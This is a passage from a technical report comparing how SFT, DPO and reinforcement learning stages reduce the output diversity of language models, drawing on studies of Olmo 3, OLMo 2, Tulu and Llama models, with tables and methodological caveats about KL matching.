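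The diversity scores for best-of-16 sampling are even less reliable, because Janiak and colleagues probably reused the SFT model's figures rather than measuring best-of-16 separately. The detailed tables leave its diversity blank, and seven of its eight overall scores are identical to the SFT model's to three decimal places. The eighth differs only because of the apparent misprint. Selection clearly changed the outputs, since at a temperature of 1, 53% of the SFT model's Reddit summaries were at least as concise as the reference summaries, compared with 12% for best-of-16.

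Another experiment reversed the order of PPO and DPO just by changing the data. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras took Llama-3.1-8B models for summarising Reddit posts and measured the semantic diversity of their summaries of news articles. They tried several ways of adapting the models to news:

| Adaptation to news articles | SFT | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
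|--|--|--|--|--|
| None | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on news | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on both kinds of text | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Machine-generated labels for news | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Without adaptation, DPO was slightly more diverse than PPO, but it was less diverse in the last two rows. Fine-tuning on news made all the methods nearly equal. Without adaptation, the gap between PPO and GRPO, two closely related online methods, was almost five times as large as the gap between PPO and DPO. Comparing one PPO model with one DPO model therefore gives only weak evidence about the two methods in general, even when both models start from the same place.

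### Where in training the variety disappears

Many released models go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Comparing the "DPO model" with the "RL model" from such a series means comparing two stages of one pipeline.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured output diversity across the post-training stages of Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released the intermediate checkpoints. The Think models reason in writing before they answer, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models were trained without SFT or DPO. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries and stories, and computed Sentence-BERT distances between the final answers.

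Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, used a different measure on four stages of the older OLMo-2-7B. A separate language model, Qwen2.5-3B, reads ten responses to a prompt one after another. If they are alike, the earlier ones make the last one easy to predict. The score is

D = C × a

where a is the reader's surprise at the last response, in bits per byte, and C measures how plausible it finds each response alone, so that gibberish doesn't count as diverse. Khoriaty and colleagues averaged over random orders of the responses and cut all responses to a prompt to the same length.

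The table shows the change in diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base (pretrained) model's diversity. The OLMo 2 percentages were calculated for this report from the published scores.

| Models | SFT | DPO | RL | Remaining |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |
| OLMo 2, AlpacaEval prompts | −32 | −9 | −1 | 58% |
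| OLMo 2, NoveltyBench prompts | −23 | −12 | −2 | 63% |

The two measures have different scales, so the OLMo 2 models did not necessarily keep more variety than the Olmo 3 ones. Khoriaty and colleagues' score also falls when individual responses become more predictable, so some of the drop at SFT may come from the model adopting a standard assistant style. Still, EAD and Sentence-BERT distance also showed a fall in diversity on the same responses.

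In every pipeline that includes it, SFT caused the largest loss of diversity. Of the two later stages, DPO removed more diversity than reinforcement learning in the Instruct models and in OLMo 2, but DPO ran first and had more to remove. DPO removed 23 of the remaining 62 points (37%) in the Instruct models and 4 of 38 (11%) in the Think models, so its effect varied more than threefold with the starting model and the data. None of these pipelines runs reinforcement learning before DPO, so comparing them can't show how much the order matters.

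The SFT data differed too. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other AI models, and the Instruct models from 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think models' steeper loss of diversity to their narrower data. However, the Instruct models started SFT from the Think SFT checkpoint, so their SFT raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's. This is good evidence that broader data can restore diversity, but the Instruct models' figure of −38 does not measure the effect that SFT on that data alone would have had on the base model.

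RL-Zero appears to be the strongest evidence in favour of reinforcement learning because it kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but its models may have stayed diverse simply because they had moved so little from the base model. They had improved little on many of the tasks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, they solved between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. Judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, as they would if training had hardly changed the writing.

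Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used no KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training without one can partly reverse the narrowing caused by DPO, citing the 4-point recovery in the Think models. They had no models trained with a penalty for comparison, so the recovery could just as well come from the reward, the prompts or the low starting point. The Instruct models, also trained without a penalty, lost diversity at the same stage.

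### When only good answers count

Some of the variety that a model loses consists of mistakes. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose a measure that ignores them, called effective semantic diversity:

effective semantic diversity = number of different meanings among the valid outputs / number of outputs

They applied it to 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task describes input data and asks for a function that processes it, without specifying what the function should compute. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs have the same meaning if they return the same results on all the test inputs.

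A model can repeat itself more and still score higher on this measure if it also writes more valid programs with different meanings. Suppose one model writes 32 programs, of which 8 are valid, and all 8 have different meanings. Its score is 8/32, or 0.25. Another model also writes 32 programs, of which 24 are valid, but these have only 12 different meanings. Its score is 12/32, or 0.375.

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They drew 32 programs per task with each of three prompt formats. The table gives the differences between training methods in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where a positive number means that the first method named scored higher:

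| Comparison | Share valid | Effective semantic diversity | Variety of wording | Variety of syntax |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| DPO against SFT | 0.51 | 0.39 | −0.63 | −0.90 |
| RL against SFT | 3.19 | 2.49 | −1.20 | −2.43 |
| RL against DPO | 0.10 | −0.14 | −0.78 | −0.60 |

The RL models had much higher effective semantic diversity than the SFT models because far more of their programs were valid. Their code was less varied in wording and syntax, however, and among valid programs alone, they repeated the same meaning much more often than the SFT models (d = −3.12).

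The direct comparison in the last row shows no advantage for reinforcement learning over DPO on this measure, although DPO's gain over SFT was smaller than RL's and not statistically significant. The two gains over SFT come from different sets of models. The RL comparison covers only the Tulu 3 family, while the DPO comparison also includes the older Tulu 2. The Tulu 3 models in the RL group had already been trained with DPO, so the last row measures what an extra stage of reinforcement learning added.

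The ranking could also change with the number of samples. If the second model in the example above could generate only those 12 programs, it would still have 12 after 320 samples, while the first might have 80. A user who can run the programs and discard the failures might therefore prefer the SFT model. Shypula and colleagues similarly ask whether some models run out of new programs sooner.

For 100 creative-writing prompts, they replaced the validity test with an AI judge's rating of quality from 0 to 1. Each pair of stories scores the product of the two quality ratings and 1 minus their similarity. They report that preference training raised this score too, with a d of 2.76 for RL against SFT. The raw scores in the paper's appendix don't show such a gain. These are the averages over the three prompt formats for the Tulu 3 models, on a scale of 0 to 100:

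| Model | Quality | Diversity ignoring quality | Effective semantic diversity |
|--|--|--|--|
| 8B, SFT | 57.2 | 58.6 | 19.4 |
| 8B, DPO | 88.4 | 31.6 | 19.2 |
| 8B, PPO | 89.1 | 28.2 | 18.8 |
| 8B, GRPO | 90.2 | 26.9 | 19.3 |
| 70B, SFT | 62.1 | 55.1 | 19.4 |
| 70B, DPO | 89.9 | 27.4 | 18.5 |
| 70B, PPO | 90.7 | 26.0 | 18.1 |

Preference training halved the diversity of the stories but made them much better, so the range of usable stories stayed about the same on this measure.

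Karouzos and colleagues asked how much of Olmo 3's lost diversity came from losing wrong answers. They compared the Sentence-BERT distance among all 16 responses with the distance among the correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. The figure was 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two sets of coding problems. Unlike Shypula and colleagues' tasks, these coding problems specify what the function must compute, so correct solutions can differ less.

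Their experiments also include one comparison at nearly equal reward. An RL-Zero model and the final Think model, with its written reasoning switched off, each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Think model. However, the two models' KL was not equal, and the Think model had not been trained to answer without written reasoning.

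Effective semantic diversity is useful for choosing a model, but it makes a matched-KL comparison harder to interpret because, at equal KL, a method that gets higher reward will tend to score higher on it even if its good answers are no more varied. Researchers would need to plot quality and the diversity of the good answers separately.

### Which results could survive matching

Matching KL would not remove the diversity loss from SFT, because every method in a matched comparison starts from the same SFT model. The data would probably still affect diversity. In the news-summary experiment, the SFT model's diversity ranged from 0.07 to 0.46 depending on the data, before preference training had added any KL.

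In Olmo 3, EAD on story prompts rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between the base model and the final Think model, while Sentence-BERT distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The final model used more varied words to write more similar stories. The two measures could also disagree at matched KL, so a study that reported only EAD could rank two methods in the wrong order.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning after DPO reduces diversity so little, because the averages include many tasks that it did not target. On GSM8K, which is close to its training problems, reinforcement learning lowered the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's, whereas DPO had slightly increased diversity. KL may also have been much higher on maths prompts than on stories, so researchers would have to match it separately for each task.

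The small gap between PPO and DPO in Janiak and colleagues' experiment is the least likely to remain at matched KL. It depends on the sampling temperature as well as on KL. On the first set of prompts, the SFT, PPO and DPO models had nearly the same Sentence-BERT distance, 0.068 to 0.069, at a temperature of 0.1. Raising the temperature to 1 increased the SFT model's distance by 0.19, about ten times the gap between PPO and DPO at that temperature. Karouzos and colleagues sampled Olmo 3 at 0.6 and discarded the least likely tokens, so even a KL measured in the standard way would not apply to the outputs they scored.

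Researchers could estimate the missing KL for OLMo 2 with little extra work. Khoriaty and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 without discarding any tokens and released all 12,000 responses, which are enough to estimate the KL divergence of the DPO and RL models from the SFT model over the first 100 tokens. If the last stage added almost no KL, its tiny effect on diversity would be unsurprising. An increase of several nats would be evidence that reinforcement learning can change a model substantially without making its answers more alike.
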